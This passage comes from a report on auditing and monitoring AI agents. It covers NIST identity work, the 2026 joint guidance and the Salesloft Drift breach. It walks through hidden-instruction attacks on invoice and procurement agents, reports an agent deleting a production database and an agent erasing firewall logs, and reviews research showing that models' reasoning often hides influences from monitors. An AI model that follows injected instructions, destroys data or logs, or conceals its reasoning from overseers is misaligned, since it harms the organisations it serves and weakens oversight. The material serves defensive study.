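| Earlier input | Missing | Link to the stored text the agent had read |

AU-3 calls for the first four rows and for the identity of anything else involved, which should include the agent. The organisation has to add the remaining four rows itself.

Those extra fields help the analyst when the agent follows the hidden instruction in the invoice and requests the customer list. If the agent's permissions are narrow, the authorisation server denies the request, and the record of the refusal identifies both the agent and the clerk. If the agent's job includes opening the list and writing to outsiders, the server issues a valid token and the agent sends the data out. The analyst can then see that the agent sent it, that the clerk had asked only for a summary, and that the agent had just read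 invoice 4471.

Several readers who commented on NIST's August post regard the misuse of valid permissions as the main limit of identity controls. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Another noted that an agent can drift from what the person originally wanted even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Both points apply to the invoice agent with wide permissions. A separate identity would still help once someone noticed the leak, because the security team could revoke the agent's credentials without revoking the clerk's. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents wanted this kind of containment because an agent connected to several services may keep acting after a team has isolated one machine.

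If an agent records its own actions, an attacker who misleads the agent may also corrupt the record. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a security executive, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs from the system that received the request. It also criticises the October 2026 incident practices for omitting identities and tokens from their monitoring layers. In the worked request, the invoice store and the authorisation server provide evidence independent of the agent.

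An organisation can still lose the distinction between agents if their requests pass through a proxy. Many organisations place this intermediary program between agents and outside services so that the agents never handle passwords. Thakker warns that if the proxy uses one shared credential, every agent looks identical in the logs. The outside service records the proxy, and only the proxy's own log can connect the request to invoice agent 3.

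Agents that start other agents make the record longer. If the invoice agent passes a French invoice to a translation agent, the OAuth extension allows the token to list both agents, one nested inside the other. The receiving server bases its decision on the clerk and the most recent agent, and the earlier agent is listed only for information. This record is enough for an investigator, but it does not by itself stop authority from growing along the chain. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to help narrow authority at each handover. The record may also need to name more than one person. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists agents acting for multiple users as a separate case. If five clerks share an agent in a group chat, the record needs to show whose message prompted each action.

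### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, began work on AI agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes five areas of work. Three are identifying agents, authorising them, and linking them to the users who delegate to them. The other two are logging, which should connect each action to the agent's identity, and tracking where an agent's prompts and other input came from, so that their origin can influence what the agent may do.

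The last area could do the most to protect the invoice agent. If the authorisation server were notified that the agent had just read an invoice from outside the company, it could block outgoing mail for the rest of the task. That would stop the attack even if nobody recognised the hidden instruction. It would also block a legitimate reply to the supplier, so an organisation would need a way to make exceptions.

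Booth and colleagues present most of their ideas as questions, including how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to bind an agent's action to a person's authorisation. Logging intent is much harder than logging actions. A server can confirm that a message left at 9:14, but the agent's stated reason is only more text from the model. A misled agent might truthfully report that it was following an instruction in an invoice, or might give a reason that the attacker had supplied. Tamper-proof storage would protect either statement from alteration but would not verify that it was true.

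The paper covered only agents inside an enterprise. It excluded models that only answer questions and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the center has since decided to include consumer uses, and that the paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached.

Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those responses for their August post, much of which concerns tokens. Many agents carry long-lived keys or bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. If an attacker copies one from a configuration file or a log, the service can't tell the attacker from the agent. Logging every token in full to get better evidence would therefore give attackers more tokens to steal. NIST recommends short-lived tokens limited to a particular service and task. It also recommends proof of possession, in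 which the sender must prove it holds a secret key matching the token, so that a copied token alone is useless.

The post referred readers to IR 8587, a draft on protecting tokens. Greatwood reports that NIST issued guidance in September for agencies and cloud providers on verifying tokens, managing them from issue to expiry, and monitoring them continuously. This is probably the finished version of that draft. Continuous monitoring matters because an attacker can use even a five-minute token until it expires. An agency could compare the address using a token with the server expected to use it, and revoke the token if they differ.

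Fisher and Galluzzo are also wary of relying on human approval. People who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. At ten seconds a request, a clerk would need more than half an hour to approve 200 tool calls, and few of the later approvals would reflect a real review, though the log would record every call as approved. An organisation would get better evidence by asking only about actions such as sending data outside the organisation, and recording exactly what it showed the clerk.

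Also in September, the center outlined a demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software development. DevSecOps was one of the three uses in the concept paper, and it is a sensible starting point because development teams already keep detailed records of who changed what. For a similar case, Thakker advises letting an agent propose a change to a company's systems under its own name and an engineer's, but requiring a separate permission and review to apply it. The log would then record the agent as author and a person as approver.

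On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as a distinct identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The tenets go further here than AU-9, which protects logs against unauthorised changes but does not rule out authorising the agent to make them.

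The project has not yet produced a working example. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and a draft project description as forthcoming. The center has published a summary of the February comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It plans to finish with a practice guide containing designs and build details from its laboratory.

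### Whether to adapt the old controls

David Soto, the security chief of Trellix, calls the government's efforts "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* NIST's overlays support his assessment, because NIST had scheduled the one for agents last. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents who commented to NIST on agent security repeatedly asked for an overlay or profile specific to agents, distinct agent identities, and monitoring during operation with a way to undo actions.

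The delay matters because companies are deploying agents anyway. In May, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Better attribution would have let PocketOS identify the agent responsible, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. NIST had recommended limiting permissions in this way, a principle called least privilege, for years.

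That example supports adapting existing controls, which Soto favours. Agencies already have staff, assessors and software for SP 800-53. In its concept paper for the overlays, NIST argued that "familiar SP 800-53 controls" give organisations a foundation they can adapt to AI-specific threats, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). A new catalogue would take longer to write, and agencies would have to run it alongside the old one.

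Industry opinion leans the same way. Galluzzo said that respondents were divided over whether to develop existing identity standards or replace them, and that more of them favored developing them. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the center begins this kind of project. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, argued on NIST's August post that existing identity systems make every agent depend on the administrators of the organisation that runs it, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. This problem is serious for a shopping agent that deals with ten merchants, but much smaller for an invoice agent that works within a single company.

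How often NIST revises the framework may matter more than its age. An industry coalition warned that static or rarely updated guidance would fall behind, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The center's rolling comments and short posts partly address this concern, but they are not binding. The overlays will also be optional, since NIST leaves organisations to apply them "on an as-needed basis". Once the overlays are finished, OMB could require civilian agencies to use them, as it did with its logging rules.

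A civilian agency doesn't have to wait for that, because the catalogue allows it to add controls to its minimum set. It could adopt IA-9 now to give each agent an identity and AU-10 to keep evidence of the agent's most consequential actions. It would still need products that can pass two names through every service the agent uses, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its tenets.

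## The 2026 joint guidance on AI agents

Until NIST finishes its overlay for agents, organisations that already run them can use *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with the NSA, CISA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies issued it on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) announced it to subscribers the next day. The guidance mainly concerns agents that run on language models. It is advisory and sets no deadlines or minimum requirements.

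The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to fit agents into their existing security frameworks rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline, because agents run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. For US agencies, the existing framework is increasingly Zero Trust.

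### Five kinds of risk

| Risk | What can go wrong | The six agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Permissions go unchecked after start-up | A customer support agent keeps relying on old approvals after an attacker takes over one of its components |
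| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs updates also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider asked it to |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept each other's false outputs, and one of them picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide how |

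Three of these examples are also monitoring failures. The procurement agent's logs look legitimate, the update agent destroys the evidence, and the payment agents leave records that nobody can piece together.

### Monitoring and accountability

The six agencies advise operators to monitor everything an agent does, including "internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". This includes user prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. The agencies also advise operators to log changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and to use rules or behavioural baselines to trigger an alert or pause the agent. They recommend that several independent monitoring systems check the agent's own reports against system logs.

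The guidance recommends, among other checks, that operators compare an agent's current objectives with an approved specification before the agent acts, and flag any mismatch between its stated intentions and its actions. Both checks depend on text that the model generates.

The six agencies also recommend running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. Either measure would have protected the firewall logs in their example.

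The joint guidance acknowledges that full logging is hard. Agents produce long, repetitive and loosely structured records, they can work faster than people can review, and their tools may operate outside what the organisation monitors. To handle the volume, the guidance recommends "storage-efficient logging methods" but doesn't name any.

None of this advice refers to the Department of War's capabilities, although the NSA had published its guidelines for them three months earlier. A military command therefore has to decide for itself whether a record of an agent's memory belongs under log parsing, behaviour baselines or none of the capabilities.

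The six agencies recommend that policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk, but they do not say whether that should be the developer, the vendor or the operator. They say system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

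For investigations, the six agencies suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in how people, software and safeguards interacted. This suits agents well because when an agent follows a hidden instruction, the model, the permissions and the missing approval have all contributed.

### Agent inventories

The six agencies recommend a trusted registry of agents. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity and an approved role, and the operator regularly compares the registry with the agents running. The organisation denies access to any agent or key not listed there. A second registry covers third-party components, and agents may use only approved versions of approved tools.

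The joint guidance denies access to unlisted agents, so they shouldn't be able to work at all. This is stronger than the inventory requirement in OMB's logging rules, under which a system can reach Level 3 with a tenth of its assets unlisted. But an unlisted agent may still get in by using an employee's login, because the organisation already accepts those credentials.

Comparing the registry with the agents actually in use also requires an independent way to find those agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the company Token Security, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems, according to TechInformed. Respondents could presumably report only agents they had since discovered, so the true share may well be higher.

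Agents that start other agents make the registry harder to maintain. The six agencies want operators to prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. An investigator could use that record to trace an agent that existed for two minutes back to a registered one.

The guidance is voluntary, and its registry lists identities and roles, not everything that each agent can reach. Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, therefore overstates it when he describes it as making knowledge of what an agent can reach "a named federal security requirement". He is right, though, that an agent gains access as developers connect it to more systems, so a list made on its first day soon becomes misleading.

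### A decision for every request

The six agencies advise organisations to align their controls for agents with common Zero Trust principles and with NIST's Special Publication 800-207. That publication does not firmly specify whether to check each request or each session, but for agents the agencies recommend checking identity and permission "using a centralised policy decision point for each request".

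The 2026 joint guidance also recommends that an agent supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and prove that it is running unmodified code. Operators should also give agents trust scores and lower those scores after unusual behaviour.

Frequent checks limit the damage from an outdated approval, as with the customer support agent in the table. If each check took 20 milliseconds, a session with 200 tool calls would take only four seconds longer. However, every agent depends on a central decision point, so an outage there would stop all of them.

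A misled agent can still pass all of these checks, even the one on its code, because only the text it read has changed. The six agencies say that agents should consider how far they can trust a source of data, but this leaves the judgement to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. It would be safer to give the policy decision point information about where the agent's input came from, as Booth and colleagues proposed at NIST.

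### A supplier's hidden instruction

In the six agencies' procurement example, an attacker uses a compromised tool to make an AI agent change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Hidden text can have the same effect without a compromised tool. Suppose a contracting officer at a federal agency asks a procurement agent to compare three bids for laptops. One bid contains an instruction in white text to upload the file of rival prices to an outside website for verification. The agent follows the instruction and uploads the file.

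| Record | Who would keep it | What it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Most organisations | The agent logged in with its own credentials from its usual server |
| File access | Most organisations | The agent opened three bids and the price file, all of which it may read |
| Network traffic | Most organisations | The agent's server sent 2 megabytes over an encrypted connection to an outside site |
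| Prompt | Those following the joint guidance | The officer asked only for a comparison |
| Tool calls and their results | Those following the joint guidance | The text of each bid, including the hidden line, then the upload with its file and destination |
| Memory | Those following the joint guidance | Anything the agent saved from this task or recalled from an earlier one |
| Internal reasoning | Those following the joint guidance | Possibly a remark about the supplier's request, possibly nothing |
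| Decisions | Those following the joint guidance | The agent chose to upload the file, and the policy decision point allowed it |

The login and file records look normal. An analyst might question the network record if the agent had never contacted that site before, but still couldn't tell whether the officer had requested the upload, the agent had malfunctioned or someone had attacked it.

The result of the tool call that opened the second bid reveals the cause, because it contains the instruction. The prompt shows that the officer was not at fault, and the upload call shows what left the agency, but neither shows why. The six agencies' main monitoring list includes tool calls but doesn't mention what the tools return. Elsewhere, the agencies advise logging tool results in human-readable form and recording what information an agent retrieved. An operator who worked only from the main list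 could miss the most important evidence.

A human-readable log also has to contain the text as the model received it. If the agency saved an image of the supplier's page instead, a reviewer would see a white margin and miss any text hidden there.

Even a complete log may not show which of many documents caused an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a review of 71 works, argues for records that link each piece of evidence to the steps that used it. It distinguishes influence from support because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain, and few of the reviewed systems are reported to protect their records against tampering.

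For the procurement agent, an analyst could make the link by searching everything the agent had read for the outside site's address. If the address appeared only in the second bid, that would be strong evidence. The analyst could also rerun the task with and without that bid, several times each because the agent may behave differently from run to run.

The memory record matters if the attack is slower. The hidden line might be an instruction to remember that all price files need outside verification. The agent could save this on Monday and upload a different file on Thursday, when the supplier's document was no longer in its context. Thursday's prompt and tool results would look harmless, and only the saved note would connect the upload to Monday's session.

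Two other parts of the guidance might have prevented the loss. The agency would have needed a person's approval to send data out of the network, and it arguably shouldn't have given an agent rival suppliers' prices, because they don't qualify as "non-sensitive".

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Internal reasoning is the most doubtful item on the monitoring list, and the six agencies don't define it. In practice, an operator can usually record only the chain of thought, the working text that many models write before answering or calling a tool. The procurement agent might write that it found a verification request in the supplier's document and will upload the prices first, which would give an analyst the likely cause. But this text is not a direct record of the model's computation, and a model can act on something it never writes down.

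Many operators can't obtain the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning as of May 2026, while Anthropic's settings varied by model and some models omitted the reasoning by default. An agency that kept such a default could have no reasoning in its log. Developers have reason to withhold the text, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). An agency can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers.

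Researchers usually test the honesty of a model's written reasoning by asking it a question with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, then count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

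Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint was information from unauthorised access to an answer key, but 35.5% when it was a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

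These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Classifying the same answers a different way raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Final answers disclosed much less than the reasoning did. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same dataset, reports that reasoning and final answers diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. An agency that keeps only an agent's final replies therefore loses a lot of evidence.

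How an influence reaches the model also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on four kinds of task. The models received the same irrelevant detail either as a passing remark or as an instruction to act on it and conceal having done so. A second model then searched their reasoning for the influence. Its task was easier than an analyst's because the researchers told it exactly what to look for.

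| Task | Influence found: instruction | Influence found: passing remark or pattern | Same, with a prompt to ignore side issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | About 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

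The models often revealed the instruction despite being ordered to conceal it, but passing remarks could change their behaviour with almost no disclosure. The last column should worry anyone deploying agents, because a developer might well tell an agent to concentrate on practical factors. In the first task, that instruction barely reduced the remark's influence but removed most of the evidence of it.

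Duzan and Cooper Stickland could examine only summaries of the Anthropic models' reasoning in this experiment. They also found that disclosure improved when a model had to work through several steps to act on the detail. In a subset of the two-option task, detection rose from 12% to 51%.

The procurement agent reads the hidden line through a tool, and Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether that makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and placed identical text either in the user's message or in a tool result. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

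unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers followed the preference and the reasoning recorded this in 60% of those answers, unrecorded influence would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results in all 15 models.

Gema and colleagues also asked a model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify the influenced answers. Also showing it the reasoning helped slightly when the preference came from the user's message, but they found no clear benefit when it came from a tool. A weaker monitoring model gained a little in both cases.

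The six agencies recommend making agents show where key parts of a response came from. Gema and colleagues tested a similar approach by instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source. In seven models, the instruction narrowed the gap between how well they recorded influence from tool results and from user messages. It widened the gap in four others. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording influence from the user.

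None of these experiments matches the procurement case exactly. A hidden instruction is explicit, which made disclosure more likely in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results, but it arrives through a tool, which made disclosure less likely in Gema and colleagues' results. Their models also continued from a single scripted tool call and were given preferences rather than attacks.

The experiments show how little an analyst can conclude when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a hidden instruction. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% probability that there is one, and that agents never mention an instruction that wasn't there. If agents disclose real influences 69.7% of the time, the lack of a mention lowers that probability to about 23%. If they disclose only 16%, the probability falls only to 46%. A mention is much more informative, because the analyst can check it against the supplier's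 document.

Some researchers think these tests are too harsh on written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that searching for words can mislead because a model may mention a hint at the end without having used it. Reasoning can also be useful in practice. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught an incident involving its agents and the company Hugging Face.

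The six agencies' advice to compare stated intentions with actions seems less promising. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this in simulated poker, where software could check every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When Wang extracted the decision from free text instead of a labelled field, the apparent rate was 22–26%, mostly because of extraction errors. A monitor that read decisions from free text would therefore raise many false alarms. It would also miss the procurement attack, because the misled agent intends to upload the file and then uploads it.

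Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns. An agency that relies on recorded reasoning should retest that reasoning whenever it changes models. It should keep the reasoning where it can, but check it against the tool results.

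### Why Model Context Protocol traffic is hard to inspect

The agent's tool calls might well use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to tools and data. Anthropic popularised it in November 2024. The agent's software turns the model's request into an MCP message and sends it to an MCP server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

Kovalsky writes that MCP traffic doesn't resemble what most inspection tools were built to handle. One reason is that ordinary web inspection relies heavily on addresses and request types. In many older services, requests to read and delete a file differ in address or type. With MCP, both can be messages to the same address that differ only in their contents. A tool that can't decrypt the traffic can detect only a connection, and one that can decrypt it must still parse the format.

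An inspection tool that understands the message format can still miss an attack, because the dangerous part may be ordinary language. The second supplier's bid would pass through as a correctly formed result from an approved tool. To catch the attack, the inspection tool would have to recognise one sentence in the bid as an instruction to the agent. If the MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, the messages may never cross the network.

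On 20 May, three weeks after the joint guidance, the NSA published advice on the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which identifies weaknesses that make monitoring even harder. The protocol does not require a session to have an identity, so a readable message may not show who sent it. The protocol also leaves the details of audit logs to developers, many of whom record little or nothing. A server that a user has approved can change what it does without seeking approval again. In one demonstration with WhatsApp, researchers built a server that advertised a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

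The NSA recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and sending the records to the SIEM where possible. It also suggests storing hashes of the results. In the procurement agent's case, the agency could use a hash to prove which version of the supplier's document the agent had read, if it still had a copy. The hash alone couldn't reveal the hidden line, so the joint guidance's advice to keep readable results is better for finding causes.

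The NSA also advises inspecting each tool's output before passing it to the next component. It warns that security proxies designed for MCP "remain limited and are still maturing", particularly for sensitive data. It recommends a more conventional safeguard as well, an outgoing filter that allows connections only to specified outside addresses. This would have blocked the upload unless the site was already on the list.

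Like the joint guidance, the NSA's advice includes an inventory, which here lists MCP agents and tools with their versions and known flaws. The NSA also recommends regular network scans for servers that are unauthorised or that accept connections without a login. Servers can change the network ports they use, so the NSA suggests comparing each scan with the last. These scans would give an operator some of the independent evidence that a registry needs, though they could miss a server that communicates only with programs on its own machine.

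### How much federal agencies can see

A May 2026 survey of 275 federal civilian and defence IT and security leaders suggests that few agencies are ready to follow this advice. According to GovExec's *From Policy to Practice*, only 11% had fully integrated AI into their Zero Trust architecture, and 13% enforced security policy consistently across AI agents, applications, devices and cloud services. Kovalsky reports that 24% had high or complete visibility of AI interactions through application programming interfaces, which programs use to communicate with each other and agents use for many of their tool calls.

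Netskope, Kovalsky's employer, sponsored the survey, which the research firm Market Connections conducted with GovExec. Netskope staff also presented the results at GovExec's webinar *Zero Trust at the Crossroads* (2026). Netskope sells security products to federal agencies, so it benefits from findings that agencies lack visibility.

The figures are also respondents' opinions of their own systems. Kovalsky writes that 11% "of agencies" have fully integrated AI, but that 11% is about 30 of the 275 individuals surveyed, and several may work for the same agency. Even for a random sample, the margin of error on the 24% figure would be about plus or minus five percentage points.

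GovExec describes agreement that AI must be governed like any other identity as "near-universal", but Kovalsky reports 78% for what appears to be the same question. The low visibility figure may still be too high, because a leader who knows about ten agents and can monitor all of them would report complete visibility even if an eleventh was running under an employee's login.

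## The Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, an online service for keeping customer records and support requests. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift answers visitors on a company's website and connects to Salesforce, email and other services.

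The usual figure of more than 700 victims counts possible victims. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, but later accounts dropped the qualifier. Kovalsky, for example, writes that the attackers took data from more than 700. The identity company Okta was targeted but lost nothing, and CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly disclosed their involvement. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers".

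### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

Salesloft hired the incident response firm Mandiant, which Google owns, to investigate. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which includes a summary of Mandiant's findings, dates the start of the intrusion to March 2025. Between then and June, the attackers used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, to download code and add a guest user. They then entered Drift's part of Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. The summary doesn't explain how they got into the GitHub account.

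Google's threat analysts date the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. Support requests are a good place to look for these, since customers sometimes paste them in. The attackers also used Drift's tokens to access a very small number of Google email accounts.

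Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim.

| Time (UTC) | What the attackers did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with Drift's credential and listed the kinds of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Ran a broad query on support cases, which returned a fairly large amount of data |
| 14 August | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked the limits on automated requests |
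| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Logged in from a new address and began a bulk export of the cases, which took 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| 17 August, 11:15 | Deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished |

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Cloudflare learned of its own breach on 23 August, six days after the export.

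### Why the requests passed as Drift's

An access token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. When a company connects Drift to Salesforce, an administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues an access token and a refresh token, which Drift uses to get new access tokens without another login. These were bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so Salesforce treated the attackers' requests as Drift's and didn't require a password or a second identity check.

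Microsoft studied a year of such thefts, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026) reports that traffic from an approved integration sets off no sign-in alarms and blends into normal automation. That is true if defenders check only whether a login succeeded, but the attackers otherwise made little effort to imitate Drift. Some of their requests carried the software label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", and they came from addresses that Drift didn't use. The attackers also counted every account, contact and user and then exported all the support cases, which a website chat agent has no obvious reason to do.

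### Who held the records

| Record | Who held it | What a customer could get |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in Salesloft's code and cloud accounts | Salesloft and its suppliers | Nothing until Salesloft published its findings |
| Logins to the customer's Salesforce account | Salesforce | Free daily log |
| Total number of automated requests | Salesforce | Free daily log |
| Individual automated requests | Salesforce | Paid log, hourly if the customer chooses |
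| Records that each query returned | Salesforce | Paid real-time log |

Salesforce's current training page, *Learn the Core Concepts of Event Monitoring*, lists one day of retention for free log files and up to 30 days for paying customers, though the terms may have differed slightly in August 2025. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* lists a year by default for paying customers. A customer that relied on the free files and heard about the theft on 23 August would have lost the ones it needed, unless it had been copying them elsewhere every day. OMB now requires civilian agencies to keep logs for a year, so an agency would have to make those copies or pay for longer retention.

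Even some paying customers needed Salesforce's help to obtain the attackers' exact queries, and Larsen and colleagues advised victims to open a support case to request them. Salesforce also warns that some organisations don't realise they have to switch on the real-time records they have bought.

The attackers tried to remove evidence but could delete only some of it. Deleting the export job hid what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence, but its team reconstructed the sequence of events from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the attackers deleted query jobs without affecting the logs. NIST's control AU-9 is meant to keep an account separate from the log of its actions in this way.

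It is unclear who noticed the theft first. Salesforce says its security teams detected unusual activity, and Clari/Salesloft announced that it had "detected a security issue in the Drift application". Neither company specifies which signal revealed the theft. Among the customers, Cloudflare and the security company Zscaler learned of their breaches from the vendors. CyberScoop reports that Zscaler's first alert came from Salesforce a week after the theft had ended, and concerned unauthorised addresses using its Drift token.

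### Central logging

None of these companies had to follow the Department of War's capabilities, but the case is a fair test of them. Capability 7.1 calls for collecting all logs, and even slow collection could have helped Cloudflare. The attackers first logged in four and a half days before the bulk export. A free daily log file would have included that login by the next day, though perhaps not before the attackers' smaller query on 13 August, 21 hours after the login.

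Even with the file collected, someone had to notice that the login came from the wrong place. A SIEM that followed the NSA's sample filter might have dropped the login record as a routine success. The filter does forward failed authentication, which would have made it more useful to Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use its Drift token that failed because they came from an unapproved address. Okta found them only when it searched its logs after hearing about the compromise. A valid token used from an unapproved address is strong evidence of theft, and an immediate alert might have given Salesloft an earlier warning, depending on when the attempts took place.

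Customers had no access to the earliest evidence of the breach, because the attackers spent months in Salesloft's own systems before they accessed Salesforce. Salesloft says it has since improved its logging "to better detect and prevent threats". Cloudflare concedes that records of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture, but still tells security teams to get them.

### A baseline for the integration

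A useful baseline for Drift could have been very short. Salesloft says that all of Drift's traffic should come from a known set of addresses and that customers should treat any other successful connection as suspect. A customer with that list and its login records could have caught the theft without machine learning. Zscaler's baseline should have been even shorter, because it had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. Its token was still active when the attackers used it. Zscaler had planned to retire the token by the end of August, waiting to make sure it was no longer in use. Almost any request made with that token after July should have been investigated.

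Drift's behaviour gave further clues when it began counting tables and reading request limits. To notice them, a customer needed the paid logs and some record of what Drift usually did. Salesforce's anomaly alerts compare a user's activity with that user's history, and Salesforce cautions that they raise false alarms. Cloudflare believes that the attackers checked the request limits to stay under them and avoid detection. Staying under them would defeat an alert that relied on those limits alone.

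Computer Weekly's *NSA urges continuous checks to achieve zero trust* reports that Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni cites this campaign to support his complaint that application activity is neglected. He is partly right, because only application records could show what the attackers took. But the clearest warning at Okta and Zscaler was a network address, a traditional signal.

### Threat intelligence

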